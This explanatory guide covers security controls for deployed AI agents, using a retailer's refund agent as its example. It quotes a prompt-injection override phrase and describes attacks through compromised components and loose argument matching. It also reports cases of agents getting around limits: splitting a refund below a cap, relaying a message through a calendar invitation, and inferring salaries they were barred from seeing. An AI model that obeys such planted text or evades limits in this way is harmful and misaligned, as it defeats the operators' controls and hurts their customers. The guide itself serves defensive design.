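# Controls on Deployed AI Agents and How to Change Them Safely

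## What a deployed AI agent consists of and what a control does

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A chatbot responds to a complaint about a missing parcel by writing a reply, while an agent can also look up the order, check the courier's records, refund the customer and email a confirmation. Businesses use agents for customer support, sales, programming and office administration, often with nobody watching each step.

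An agent's mistakes have effects outside the conversation, so organisations put controls on their agents. A control is a technical or procedural measure that prevents, detects or limits unwanted actions by an agent, such as a spending cap, a filter on incoming text or required approval from a manager. Organisations need to revisit their controls after release because the agent's model, tools, instructions and permissions all change. Different companies sometimes make these changes, and any one change can weaken a control that worked on the earlier system.

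The term "agent" has no settled definition. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), issued in January by the US government's standards agency, describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools for discretionary actions. NIST limited its questions to systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, emphasizes that an agent directs its own tool use instead of following a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts in a loop until the task is done or a person has to decide something. Both definitions depend on discretion, which also makes agents hard to control because nobody can list the steps in advance.

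### The parts of an agent

Suppose an online retailer uses an agent for customer support. The agent reads tickets and order records, emails customers, and issues refunds of up to $50 without approval. A member of staff must approve larger refunds. The retailer rents the model from an AI company, which runs it on its own servers. Refunds go through a payments tool, and parcel tracking comes through a connector, which is linking software that a third company hosts. The retailer is the operator, meaning the organisation that deploys the agent and is responsible for its permissions. The companies that supply the model and the hosted tools are providers.

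The *model* reads text and produces text, including requests to use tools. On its own it cannot access an order or a bank account. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its context (the text the model has to work from at a given moment), passes on its tool calls and repeats this loop until the task ends. Some definitions are broader. Trivedy (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, counts everything except the model as harness, and Anthropic includes the instructions and guardrails. The narrower definition is more useful for tracking changes, because a retailer may rewrite its instructions every week but replace the software that delivers them only once a year.

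The *instructions* are the retailer's standing text, such as "refund lost parcels" and "don't promise delivery dates." *Tools* are the functions the model can request, such as reading a ticket or issuing a refund. *Memory* is whatever the agent stores in one session and reads back in another, such as a note that a customer has complained twice before. *Credentials* are the keys and tokens that prove to the order database or the payments tool that a request comes from someone entitled to make it. The *execution environment* is the machine, or a sealed-off part of one, where the agent's software runs, along with the files and network addresses the software can reach.

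### One refund, from ticket to payment

A customer writes that order 4417 never arrived and asks for the $38 back. A control can intervene at several points between that message and the refund.

1. The harness assembles the model's context from the instructions, the ticket, stored notes and descriptions of the tools. A filter can screen the ticket here, and the harness can leave out records that the task does not need.
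2. The harness sends the context to the AI company's servers, and the model returns a request to look up the order and track the parcel. The model's training acts at this point by making some requests likelier than others.
3. The request reaches a policy decision point, the component that decides whether each requested action is allowed. Looking up order 4417 passes. A request for the whole customer list should not.
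4. The harness makes the call with its credential. The shipping connector replies that the courier lost the parcel, and the reply enters the context as new text, which the retailer can screen as it screened the ticket.
5. The model requests a refund of $38. The policy decision point compares the amount with the $50 cap and lets it through.
6. The payments tool moves the money. It can apply rules of its own, such as paying only to the card that the customer used.
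7. The agent emails the customer, and the harness logs what happened. Monitoring can still catch a mistake at this stage, though someone then has to get the money back.

Most chances to stop a bad refund come before the payment, when stopping it is still easy. The United Nations University also describes the harness as a practical place to intervene, because the risks arise between the model's output and the external action. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, issued jointly with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends controls more broadly, wherever information enters or leaves the system, including user inputs, tool calls and the model itself.

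It matters a good deal where the $50 cap sits. If the retailer writes it only into the instructions, the cap is a probabilistic control, one that works only some of the time, because the model will usually comply and occasionally won't. If the payments credential refuses any refund above $50, the cap is a deterministic control: a fixed rule outside the model, which holds whatever the model has just read. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* draws the same line. Training and classifiers shape what an agent tends to do, while limits on the environment settle what it is able to do. (A fuller scheme sorts controls into four layers: model, tools, harness and environment.)

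Many of these limits apply *least privilege*, the old security principle of giving an agent only the access its task requires. The joint guidance gives two examples of violations: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The principle also applies within a single tool. Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its March submission to NIST that an agent that has to make payments does not necessarily have to pay arbitrary recipients. The refund agent should therefore have a credential that can return money to the original card and do nothing else with the retailer's account. The shipping connector needs a tracking number but not the customer's purchase history.

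### Who controls which part

The retailer answers for the agent, but it controls only some of the parts.

| Part of the refund agent | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Model | The AI company that hosts it |
| Harness | The retailer, or the vendor of the agent platform if it bought one |
| Instructions | The retailer |
| Payments tool | The payments company; the retailer sets limits on its own account |
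| Shipping connector | The company that hosts it |
| Memory | The agent in the course of its work, and the retailer |
| Credentials | The retailer decides what to grant; the tool's provider can revoke them |
| Execution environment | The retailer and its cloud host |

Users have less control than any of these parties, but they have some. Customers write the tickets, the ticket text goes directly into the model's context, and a note about the ticket may end up in memory.

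Commercial agents show the same split. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents using public information available by the end of 2025. Almost all of them relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so a safety regression (a safeguard that worked before a change and fails after it) in one family could affect many products at once. One case study covers HubSpot, a business software company whose agent builder selects the model automatically. The business that deploys the agent cannot inspect how the model behaves, and HubSpot cannot foresee every way its customers will use their agents. Staufer and colleagues conclude that no single party bears clear responsibility. Their index leaves out agents that companies build for internal use, but a retailer that rents its model is in much the same position.

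An operator often cannot prevent an upstream change because it has no copy of the component that changes. The retailer sends text to a model on the AI company's machines and gets text back. If the company alters the model, the retailer cannot keep running the old one. A provider may offer fixed versions, but the retailer can use them only until the provider retires them. Hosted tools raise the same problem. Anthropic notes that an operator can read the code of a locally installed tool and pin its version, whereas a remote tool can change behaviour at any point after approval. The retailer still controls what it sends, what it accepts back, which credentials it grants, and whether it calls the service at all.

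### Attack, misuse and authorised harm

Harm can come from an attacker, a person misusing the agent, or an uncompromised agent that acts within its permissions in a way nobody intended. The refund agent is exposed to all three, and a control that stops one may have no effect on another.

In *prompt injection*, the attack peculiar to agents, someone plants text in material an agent reads in order to redirect the agent. In Anthropic's example, someone sends a user an email telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. The attack can work because instructions and data both reach the model as text in its context, and Anthropic told NIST that an agent has no reliable way to tell legitimate tool output from instructions hidden inside it. A ticket or the status field that the shipping connector returns could carry such text. Wallsten and Lam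 (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, reviewed more than 80 comments that NIST received and found that prompt injection through outside content was the consensus top threat.

Attackers can also get in through an agent's components. The joint guidance describes a customer support agent much like the retailer's. Its operator adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing the component's privileges, and an attacker takes the component over. The agent keeps relying on permission decisions it cached at start-up, and the attacker moves from account data to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

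Misusing an agent takes no technical skill. A customer can lie to it about a parcel, as customers lied to human clerks. Insiders can do worse. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Misuse also includes carelessness, such as ordering a destructive command without understanding it.

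The remaining source of harm, and the least familiar, is an agent acting on an interpretation of an instruction that the user didn't intend. Anthropic asked NIST to consider an agent told to "delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user wants to delete only the messages that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every message that meets either. Suppose the inbox holds 600 emails from the last month and 200 from that person, with 15 in both groups. The user expected to lose 15 emails and loses 600 + 200 − 15 = 785. Nobody attacked the agent, and the user had given it permission to delete mail. The wording favours the agent's interpretation, so it is awkward to call this a malfunction.

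Anthropic added two cases. In one, an agent without email access relays a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. In the other, an agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budget documents, offer letters and public information that it is allowed to read. The refund agent could similarly pay an $80 claim as two $40 refunds, each under the cap.

Anthropic argued that existing definitions of a security incident do not cover such cases. The standard US definition covers events that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority". An agent that uses access its user granted arguably has that authority. NIST's guide to incident response gives seven example incidents, all of which begin with an attacker. This matters because teams that watch for stolen passwords and odd network traffic will not notice a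 system with valid credentials pursuing the wrong goal.

Anthropic says that neither half of the definition fits its examples. Its argument is stronger on authority than on the kind of harm, because 785 missing emails are clearly a loss of availability. Two months earlier, NIST's request for information had listed the risk that uncompromised models might still threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity, but there was no matching incident definition. According to Wallsten and Lam, Microsoft made the same complaint as Anthropic. In September 2026, OpenAI responded to reports about its agents' conduct on a wiki by saying that the field had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour that does not look like a traditional security incident (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was developing its own reporting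 framework.

Such behaviour has already occurred. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents and excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR believes most of the incidents happened in real use. All 24 come from publications by Anthropic or OpenAI, often with little detail, so they don't show how common the problem is among ordinary operators.

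### Why a tested control may not survive a change

Change management is the process by which an organisation proposes, assesses, approves, tests, releases and records changes to a system. For the refund agent, it means that nobody edits the instructions or raises the cap without going through this process, and that the retailer can say afterwards what changed and when. The process usually starts with a proposal, but an upstream change may come without a proposal or warning, in which case the retailer first has to notice it.

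A test result applies only to the configuration that was tested. If the retailer relies on a probabilistic control, such as the model turning down suspicious claims, a new model may turn down fewer. Deterministic controls can fail after a change too. Suppose the payments tool counts money in cents, and the retailer's check refuses any amount above 5,000. If the payments company switches its interface to dollars, the check still runs, but the cap rises from $50 to $5,000. The joint guidance warns more generally that unnoticed incompatibilities between an agent's tightly coupled components can make the whole system fail.

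A more capable model can also expose a gap in the controls. Anthropic reports that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody wrote down. For example, a cap on each refund with no cap on the total might never cause trouble with one model, but could fail in the first week with another that splits an $80 claim into refunds below the cap.

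Operators can't rely much on other people's tests here. Staufer and colleagues found that only four of the 30 agents in the index had agent-specific safety documentation, and that few evaluations covered the agent as a whole instead of the underlying model. A provider's results therefore describe a model without the retailer's tools, instructions or credentials. In its request, NIST asked how far the effectiveness of controls varies with changes to the model, the scaffolding and the tools, and how updating an agent differs from updating other software. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that established cyber security practices remain relevant but need adapting to agents. As part of adapting them, operators must decide how much to retest after a change. Most could not run a full round of tests after every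 edited sentence in an agent's instructions, so they have to sort changes by risk.

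## How controls are classified

An operator that wants to know which controls a change might weaken needs a list of its controls and, if the list is long, a way to organize it. Regulators, standards bodies and AI companies have proposed sorting controls by where they sit, what they do about an unwanted action, whether software or people carry them out, and how far anyone can rely on them. Most of these schemes are compatible, because one control can have a place in all of them. But two prominent schemes that sort by location put the same control in different places.

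### Location

Sorting controls by location helps an operator work out who can change them. For example, the AI company can change anything trained into the model, while the retailer's staff maintain the firewall.

The US scheme comes from the January 2026 request for information by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which suggested three categories. *Model-level* controls act on the model itself, for instance by making it more robust to prompt injection. *Agent system-level* controls include prompt engineering, restrictions on data or tools, and continuous monitoring. *Human oversight* controls include approvals for consequential actions, the management of sensitive and untrusted data, and network access permissions. NIST said that answers "may include" these categories, so they were a prompt for commenters and shouldn't be judged as a finished taxonomy.

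Anthropic replied in March with four layers: the model, the tools it can use, the harness, and the environment. Least privilege applies most directly to the tools. Logging and verification belong in the harness, because every action passes through it. The environment includes the sandbox (a sealed-off space for running software), limits on which files the agent can reach, and rules on network egress (traffic leaving the agent's machine).

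Anthropic had a practical reason for classifying controls this way. Most security testing concentrates on whether someone can manipulate the model, but the harness and the environment determine how much damage follows if someone does. Suppose a planted instruction gets the refund agent to send customer records to a stranger. The same model failure exposes one customer's details if the agent can open only the order it is working on, but causes a serious breach if the agent can read the retailer's whole database and reach any address on the internet.

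The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's government regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), sorts controls by component. It gives sample controls for planning, tools, protocols and interactions between agents. For example, a tool can require strict input formats, and agents can exchange structured messages instead of free text so that fewer stray instructions pass between them. The framework names access controls, guardrails and human approvals as the main types of control. It lists logging and monitoring as a separate component, although most definitions of a control cover measures that detect unwanted actions, including the definition NIST implied by giving monitoring as an example.

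### Function, means and strength

Security staff have long sorted controls by function. Preventive controls stop an unwanted action, detective controls reveal it, and corrective controls limit or reverse its effects. They use this scheme mainly to find gaps. For example, a retailer might discover that it has seven ways to stop a bad refund but no agreed way to get the money back.

US agencies use longer lists of functions. NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework has six: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes a draft profile that keeps all six and adds considerations specific to AI. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents that arise while organisations train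 or evaluate agents. They grouped the practices under prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

The October document also supplies some of the vocabulary that Anthropic and Microsoft had found missing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it defines an "SI control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which US federal agencies must now write in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order of September 2026.) The agencies count an action as instructed if an attacker directed it, so a refund triggered by planted text falls outside the definition. Splitting a claim to get under the cap could fall inside it, if the retailer considers the action significant. The retailer's detective and corrective controls have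 to handle both cases.

Controls can be classified as technical or procedural. Software or hardware carries out a technical control, while a procedural control depends on people following an agreed step, such as reading a sample of the week's refunds. Many controls combine the two. For example, a payments tool can hold any refund over $50 until a member of staff approves it. The hold is technical, while reading the claim and deciding whether it is genuine is procedural. A retailer that tests only the hold has not tested the staff review, and Anthropic warns that this kind of review gets less effective over time because people who see hundreds of approval prompts get used to clicking through them.

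The distinction between deterministic and probabilistic controls concerns strength, and it is probably the most useful of these axes for deciding what to trust with money. IMDA recommends considering deterministic safeguards over instructions in the prompt, especially for higher-risk actions. For example, an operator can block a tool that the agent must not use, or build a required procedure into the workflow. IMDA adds that users tend to write prompt-layer safeguards inconsistently, but it considers model-based safeguards more suitable where nobody can define the risk in a fixed rule. For instance, no list of banned words would catch every insulting email the refund agent might send to a customer.

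One of IMDA's case studies describes an agent that uses both kinds of control. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built the agent to fill in security questionnaires. Early versions gave inaccurate answers when the source folder held several editions of a document, some of them expired. The team reorganised the sources with version and expiry data so that only current documents reached the agent. They also had a second model criticise each answer, and stopped the run if the answer still failed after three rounds. The expiry rule is deterministic, while the second model is probabilistic and checks things that the rule can't, such as whether the evidence supports the answer.

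A deterministic control applies its rule consistently, but the rule can still be wrong. The refund cap, for example, rose to $5,000 when the payments company switched from cents to dollars.

### Ten controls on the refund agent

The table classifies ten controls that the retailer might use. NIST and Anthropic give only a few examples for each category, so some placements involve judgement.

| Control | NIST category | Anthropic layer | Function | Means | Strength |
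|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist injected instructions | Model | Model | Preventive | Technical | Probabilistic |
| Instruction not to promise delivery dates | Agent system | Harness | Preventive | Technical | Probabilistic |
| Filter that screens tickets for planted text | Agent system or human oversight | Model | Preventive | Technical | Probabilistic |
| Payments credential that refuses refunds above $50 without sign-off | Agent system | Tools | Preventive | Technical | Deterministic |
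| Staff decision on each refund above $50 | Human oversight | No clear place | Preventive | Procedural | Probabilistic |
| List of network addresses the agent may contact | Human oversight | Environment | Preventive | Technical | Deterministic |
| Log of every tool call | Agent system | Harness | Detective | Technical | Deterministic |
| Alert on unusual refund patterns | Agent system | Harness | Detective | Technical | Probabilistic |
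| Switch that revokes the payments credential | Agent system | Tools or environment | Corrective | Technical | Deterministic |
| Procedure for recovering a mistaken refund | No clear place | No clear place | Corrective | Procedural | Probabilistic |

A control's function and strength are independent. The log is deterministic because the harness writes an entry for every call, but it does not block any of them. The ticket filter is preventive but will miss some attacks.

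The network list shows the disagreement over location most clearly. NIST put network access permissions under human oversight, and Anthropic put network egress in the environment. Each placement is partly right, because a person decides which addresses the agent needs and a firewall enforces that decision. The choice of category can affect who maintains the list. A retailer that files it under human oversight may leave it to the manager who approves access, while one that files it under environment may leave it to the infrastructure team. Someone has to check both that the list is still correct and that the firewall still enforces it.

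The ticket filter is also hard to classify. NIST named managing untrusted data as a form of human oversight, and a customer's ticket is untrusted data, but the filter is software around the model, so it fits the agent system category at least as well. Anthropic discusses classifiers of this kind alongside trained behaviour. Staff approval doesn't clearly fit any of Anthropic's four layers either. Elsewhere in the same filing, the company places permission prompts in a "product layer", which isn't one of the four.

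Anthropic says that where a control is implemented matters less than the behaviour it produces. That is reasonable advice for product designers, but less so for operators tracking changes. Anthropic's example is a warning before an irreversible action, which can come from a classifier in the product, the model's training or a label in the tool's description. For the refund agent, the retailer would control the classifier, the AI company the training and the payments company the label. The warning would look the same whatever its source, but the source would determine which company could remove it.

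A classification can also leave out credentials. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, points out that the October practices list the model, harness, host and network as layers to monitor but omit identity, meaning the tokens and access grants a deployed agent uses to act. A security company has an interest in finding gaps, but this one matters to the retailer because the payments company keeps its own record of each refund made with the retailer's credential, and the agent cannot edit that record.

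### How control catalogues are built

An operator can use a classification to sort the controls it has and a catalogue to choose the controls it should have. The broadest catalogue in this field is NIST's Special Publication 800-53, which covers security and privacy controls for information systems in general and groups them into families such as access control and configuration management. NIST also uses overlays to adapt these general controls to a particular kind of system or use.

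In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper for five planned AI overlays, which cover generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and the work of AI developers. Digital Health Insights reports that the overlays build on baseline enterprise controls an organisation already has, so the retailer would use the single-agent overlay mainly to work out what to adapt or add for its agent.

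NIST had published neither agent overlay when it last updated its project page on October 20, 2026, fourteen months after the concept paper. The page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists only one draft, an annotated outline for predictive AI from January. The main news on the page was the project's new name, which follows the September executive order. The project was previously called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). NIST says the overlays will protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Anthropic had argued that those three goals don't capture every harm an authorised agent can do, so an agent overlay may leave some of those harms unaddressed.

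GovTech Singapore, the Singapore government's technology agency, has published a catalogue written specifically for agents. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, describe its method, the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework. It starts from three elements of a system:

- its components, which are the model, instructions, tools and memory
- its design, which includes how agents connect, what access they have and how the operator monitors them
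- its capabilities, meaning the actions it can take autonomously

The framework differs from others in its emphasis on capabilities. Khoo and colleagues argue that controls written for individual tools would be too granular and would soon go out of date. Several search services give an agent the same capability, while a single connector to a code repository may give it many.

An entry in the ARC risk register combines an element, a way of failing and a resulting hazard. There are three ways of failing: the agent itself fails, it is manipulated from outside, or a tool or resource malfunctions. For the refund agent, the capability "business transactions" leads to one entry on payments made outside authorised limits and another on leaked payment credentials. The capability "official communication", which covers messages an agent sends on an organisation's behalf without human oversight, leads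 to an entry on inaccurate promises. That entry would apply if the agent assured customers that their parcels would arrive on Friday.

The operator then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and adopts controls for the risks that reach its chosen thresholds. Khoo and colleagues give the example of an imaginary research agent that searches the web. The operator sets thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Prompt injection through malicious websites scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, so it meets both. Of 38 applicable risks, 10 meet the thresholds, and these require 17 controls.

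GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* contains 46 risks and 88 controls. The paper's worked examples don't quite match these totals. An imaginary coding agent has 48 applicable risks, and the research agent's list includes risks numbered 53 and 54. The examples probably date from a longer draft, so they are more useful for showing the method than for current counts.

Each ARC control also has a level. GovTech Singapore's *Controls for agentic systems* explains that an operator must adopt Level 0 controls as written, should adopt or sensibly adapt Level 1 controls, and should consider Level 2 controls, especially for high-risk systems. The levels show how strongly GovTech insists on a control, and an operator has to judge separately how often the control will work. For example, filters that detect prompt injection are at Level 0, although GovTech warns on the same page that filters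 trained on past attacks may miss new ones. Human approval of high-impact actions is only at Level 1 in the version of the register that Khoo and colleagues printed.

GovTech requires every control to address at least one risk, but it allows a risk to have no control. An operator facing such a risk must decide whether to accept it. This seems more honest than inventing a weak control. The larger limitation is that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically, as Khoo and colleagues acknowledge. The 88 controls cover known problems broadly, but how much safer they make an agent is largely unknown.

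IMDA's framework is closer to a management guide than a catalogue of controls. Version 1.5, published on May 20, 2026 and updated on June 5, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework divides the operator's work into four areas: limiting risks at the start, making people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. It gives short samples of controls and refers readers to the ARC Framework and to draft guidance from Singapore's cyber security agency for fuller lists.

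The framework's case studies show how companies combine controls, which is hard to show in a numbered list. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that limits which employee records the agent can use and how much it can transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against those limits and logs the actions it blocks. The design therefore combines a director's decision, a technical limit and a detective record for the same payment. The case study describes the design but gives no figures on errors or attacks.

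### The dispute over standards

Commenters who wrote to NIST in March 2026 broadly supported more guidance but agreed less about how specific it should be. Wallsten and Lam found that the most common position was to extend existing frameworks with overlays or profiles for agents instead of creating a separate regime. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and several trade and research groups took this view. In NIST's official summary of the comments (AI 800-5), Riggs and colleagues report wide agreement that security concerns are holding back adoption. Commenters wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

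A smaller group of commenters wanted at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model. Wallsten and Lam name Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic co-founded, in this group. Two other commenters cited research in which attackers who adapted to a model's defences got past them more than 90% of the time. The research is strong evidence against relying on a model to refuse, but it doesn't show how often real operators face such attackers or which outside layer would work best.

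BSA, a trade association for software companies, was warier of fixed rules. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it said that static policies are difficult to enforce because agents switch between tools, and that agents' unpredictable behaviour makes rule-based controls difficult. CCIA (2026), another technology trade association, wanted both kinds of defence, saying that a car needs seatbelts and brakes but also a driver who notices hazards.

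BSA's objection is stronger against some rules than others. A rule that sets the order in which the refund agent must use its tools would fail whenever a ticket needed an unusual step. But a limit on how much the agent can pay out works regardless of the steps it took. Much of the argument for a deterministic layer concerns limits like this, and BSA's objection hardly applies to them.

Anthropic told NIST that operators ultimately enforce security in the environment, and that a design which depends on perfect behaviour by the model will eventually fail. It didn't oppose hard limits, but it worried that prescriptive standards would lock in product designs before anyone knew which worked best. Coding assistants, web-browsing agents and groups of agents working in parallel need different controls, and companies are still experimenting with all of them. Anthropic therefore asked NIST to prioritise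 definitions, measurement and shared evaluations, and to set product-layer standards only if it could explain clearly what they would add.

Anthropic sells both models and agent products, so it would bear some of the burden of prescriptive rules. It complains that security testing focuses too much on the model, yet it considers model-level robustness easier to standardise than product-level controls. If NIST standardised only what was easiest, operators would get the best guidance on the model layer, which already gets the most attention. Anthropic might reply that sandboxes and narrow credentials are general enough to standardise without dictating product design, and it did ask NIST to describe secure defaults for tool developers.

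Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the field is young and agents are hard to evaluate, but concludes that this makes rigorous guidance more necessary. The two positions are compatible if the guidance is voluntary and sets out the result a control should achieve, but not if it specifies how to build an approval screen. Trade associations also asked for voluntary guidance. One that represents app developers added that standards should not assume the resources of the largest cloud companies, because that would shut out small developers.

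NIST has since moved towards deterministic access controls while leaving most product design open. In February 2026 it started an initiative to promote industry-led standards for agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. On October 27 it published ten design principles for managing agents' identities. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they include deterministic access decisions and a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient", but acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. The principles are a blog post for now, and a detailed practice guide will follow.

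### What would invalidate a control

Almost all of these schemes describe a control at a single moment. A retailer could fill in every cell of the table above and still not know which controls to retest after replacing the model or adding a tool.

A change can undermine deterministic controls as well as probabilistic ones, so a control's strength only partly indicates how vulnerable it is to change. Suppose the company behind the shipping connector moves its service to a web address that it shares with thousands of other businesses. The retailer adds the new address to its network list so that parcel tracking keeps working. The firewall still enforces the list perfectly, but an attacker can now rent space at the approved address and receive data there.

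Procedural controls depend on conditions, such as staff time, that catalogues of controls rarely list. If staff review 30 refunds a day and spend four minutes on each, the work takes two hours. If the retailer lowers the approval threshold from $50 to $20 and the number of reviews rises to 200, spending four minutes on each would take more than 13 hours. The change makes the control stricter on paper, but staff will probably start approving refunds without reading them.

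IMDA comes closest to dealing with this. It recommends that operators define what triggers a review, such as a model update, a modified tool or worsening performance, and match the depth of the review to the risk. But it doesn't connect each trigger to the controls that the change could weaken. The ARC Framework partly does, by linking each new capability to its risks and those risks to controls. However, replacing the model doesn't change the list of capabilities, so an operator relying on that list would have no reason to recheck the ticket filter.

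The October practices tie a list of checks to incident recovery. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should confirm that monitors, logging, network lists and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents. The same checks would make sense after many ordinary updates. To identify those updates, the retailer would have to add a column to its table recording what each control depends on: the connector's address for the network list, the number of daily claims for staff approval, and the unit of currency for the refund cap.

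## Limits on tools, credentials and environments

Deterministic controls limit which credentials an agent holds, which calls it can make, where its software runs and how much it can spend. Replacing the model doesn't normally change what these controls block, but their effectiveness depends heavily on how carefully the rules are written.

### Identity and credentials

Many companies connect an agent to their systems by lending it an employee's password, key or login session. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), written by a group of identity specialists, calls this the most pressing security threat to agents. Members of the group reported that AI assistants at private equity firms logged in to email and document stores as partners during work on mergers. The logs record the assistant's actions as the partner's, so an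 investigator can't tell which of them acted.

The retailer can fix this by giving the agent its own identity. It registers "refund-agent" as a separate account with its own cryptographic key, and its systems reject any agent or key that isn't on the register, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend. If the agent misbehaves, the retailer can revoke that identity without locking out an employee.

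The agent's identity shouldn't give it much access by itself. For each task, the agent presents its key and receives a token, a temporary pass that specifies what the holder can do, at which service and until when. For order 4417, the token might give read access to that one order for five minutes. The OpenID Foundation group wants most agent tokens to expire within minutes, but its members had seen a production system with tokens that lasted four months, which is close to a permanent key. The group also wants an agent to pass on less access than it has when it hands work to another agent. If the refund agent asks a translation agent to put a reply into Spanish, the translation agent's token shouldn't give access to the order database.

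*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) adds that the software behind each tool should hold the credentials, so that they never enter the model's context. The model then can't reveal the payments key, even if a planted instruction tells it to.

Operators can't always follow this advice. According to the OpenID Foundation group, direct access to most hosted models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, still required an API key in March 2026. An API key is a fixed secret that works until someone replaces it. A retailer could therefore use five-minute tokens for its own database but still need a fixed key for the model.

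### Tool lists and the policy decision point

A tool allow list names the functions an agent can call, and a gateway (a server that all the agent's calls pass through) blocks calls to any others. The refund agent's list might contain four functions, for reading an order, tracking a parcel, issuing a refund and sending an email. The list would stop the agent from changing a customer's password, but not from issuing a $5,000 refund, because that uses the same function as a $5 refund.

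The rules therefore have to cover a call's arguments, meaning the values that the model supplies with it. The gateway passes each call to the policy decision point, which might apply a rule like this one:

```
issue_refund(order, amount, currency, destination)

ALLOW  if caller is refund-agent
       and order belongs to the customer who opened the ticket
       and destination is the card that paid for the order
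       and currency is USD
       and amount is above 0 and at most 50.00
       and amount is no more than the customer paid
HOLD   for staff approval if only the 50.00 limit fails
DENY   otherwise
```

The last line makes refusal the default for any call the retailer didn't foresee. The decision point also needs its own source of facts. It should look up the card in the order database, because a model following a planted instruction could supply the attacker's card number and describe it as the customer's.

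The system that decides whether to allow an agent's actions should run where the agent can't tamper with it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway on a separate system, with rules that the agent can't read or modify, and reports that each decision takes microseconds.

Small details of a rule greatly affect how many attacks it stops. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested 33 working attack variants against four sets of rules, using 13 agent tasks and 12 tools. A list of permitted tools let through 27 of the 33. Simple checks on arguments let through 18, and more careful checks let through 6. The attacks exploited loose matching, for instance by adding a second address to a list of recipients or writing a number as text. A rule that accepts any email address ending in "shop.com", for example, also accepts one at "fakeshop.com". The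 strictest rules, which limited the agent to what the user's request needed and restricted where confidential data could go, let through one variant.

### Sandboxes, networks and budgets

Rules at the gateway cover only the calls that go through it. An agent that can write and run its own code might contact the payments service directly, so it needs a sandbox. In Podala Narasimha's design, each session gets a fresh sandbox with no credentials, usually no outside network connection, and fixed limits on memory and processing. Containers, the standard way to package software on shared machines, are too weak for this because they all share the core of the machine's operating system, and one flaw there can let code escape. Stronger sandboxes put a second operating-system core between the agent's code and the machine's own core, or give each session a small virtual machine.

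The refund agent doesn't need to run code, so the safest choice is not to let it. If the retailer later wanted the agent to write and run scripts to analyse spreadsheets of complaints, it would have to add a sandbox at the same time as the new tool.

Network limits block all outbound traffic except to listed destinations. The list has to use hostnames because the IP addresses of outside services change. For the refund agent's own machine, the list could contain only the gateway and the model provider. Data could still leave through the provider, which by design receives everything in the model's context, and through the email tool, which sends text to outsiders.

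Spending and rate limits bound the damage when the other checks fail. An agent fooled into paying one $50 refund a minute would pay out $72,000 in a day without breaking the sample rule. A daily cap of $2,000 would stop it after 40 refunds. Such limits also help when nobody is attacking. Podala Narasimha describes an agent that keeps restarting a program when the real problem is in a database. A circuit breaker would halt the agent after several failed repairs and hand the problem to a person.

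### One refund through the checks

The table follows the $38 refund for order 4417 through these checks. The figures for the daily budget are invented.

| Check | Decision on the $38 refund | What the same check would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The gateway recognises refund-agent's key and accepts the call | A call from an unregistered copy of the agent |
| Credential | The agent gets a five-minute token to read order 4417 | Reading another customer's order |
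| Tool list | Issuing a refund is on the list, so the call continues | Changing a customer's password |
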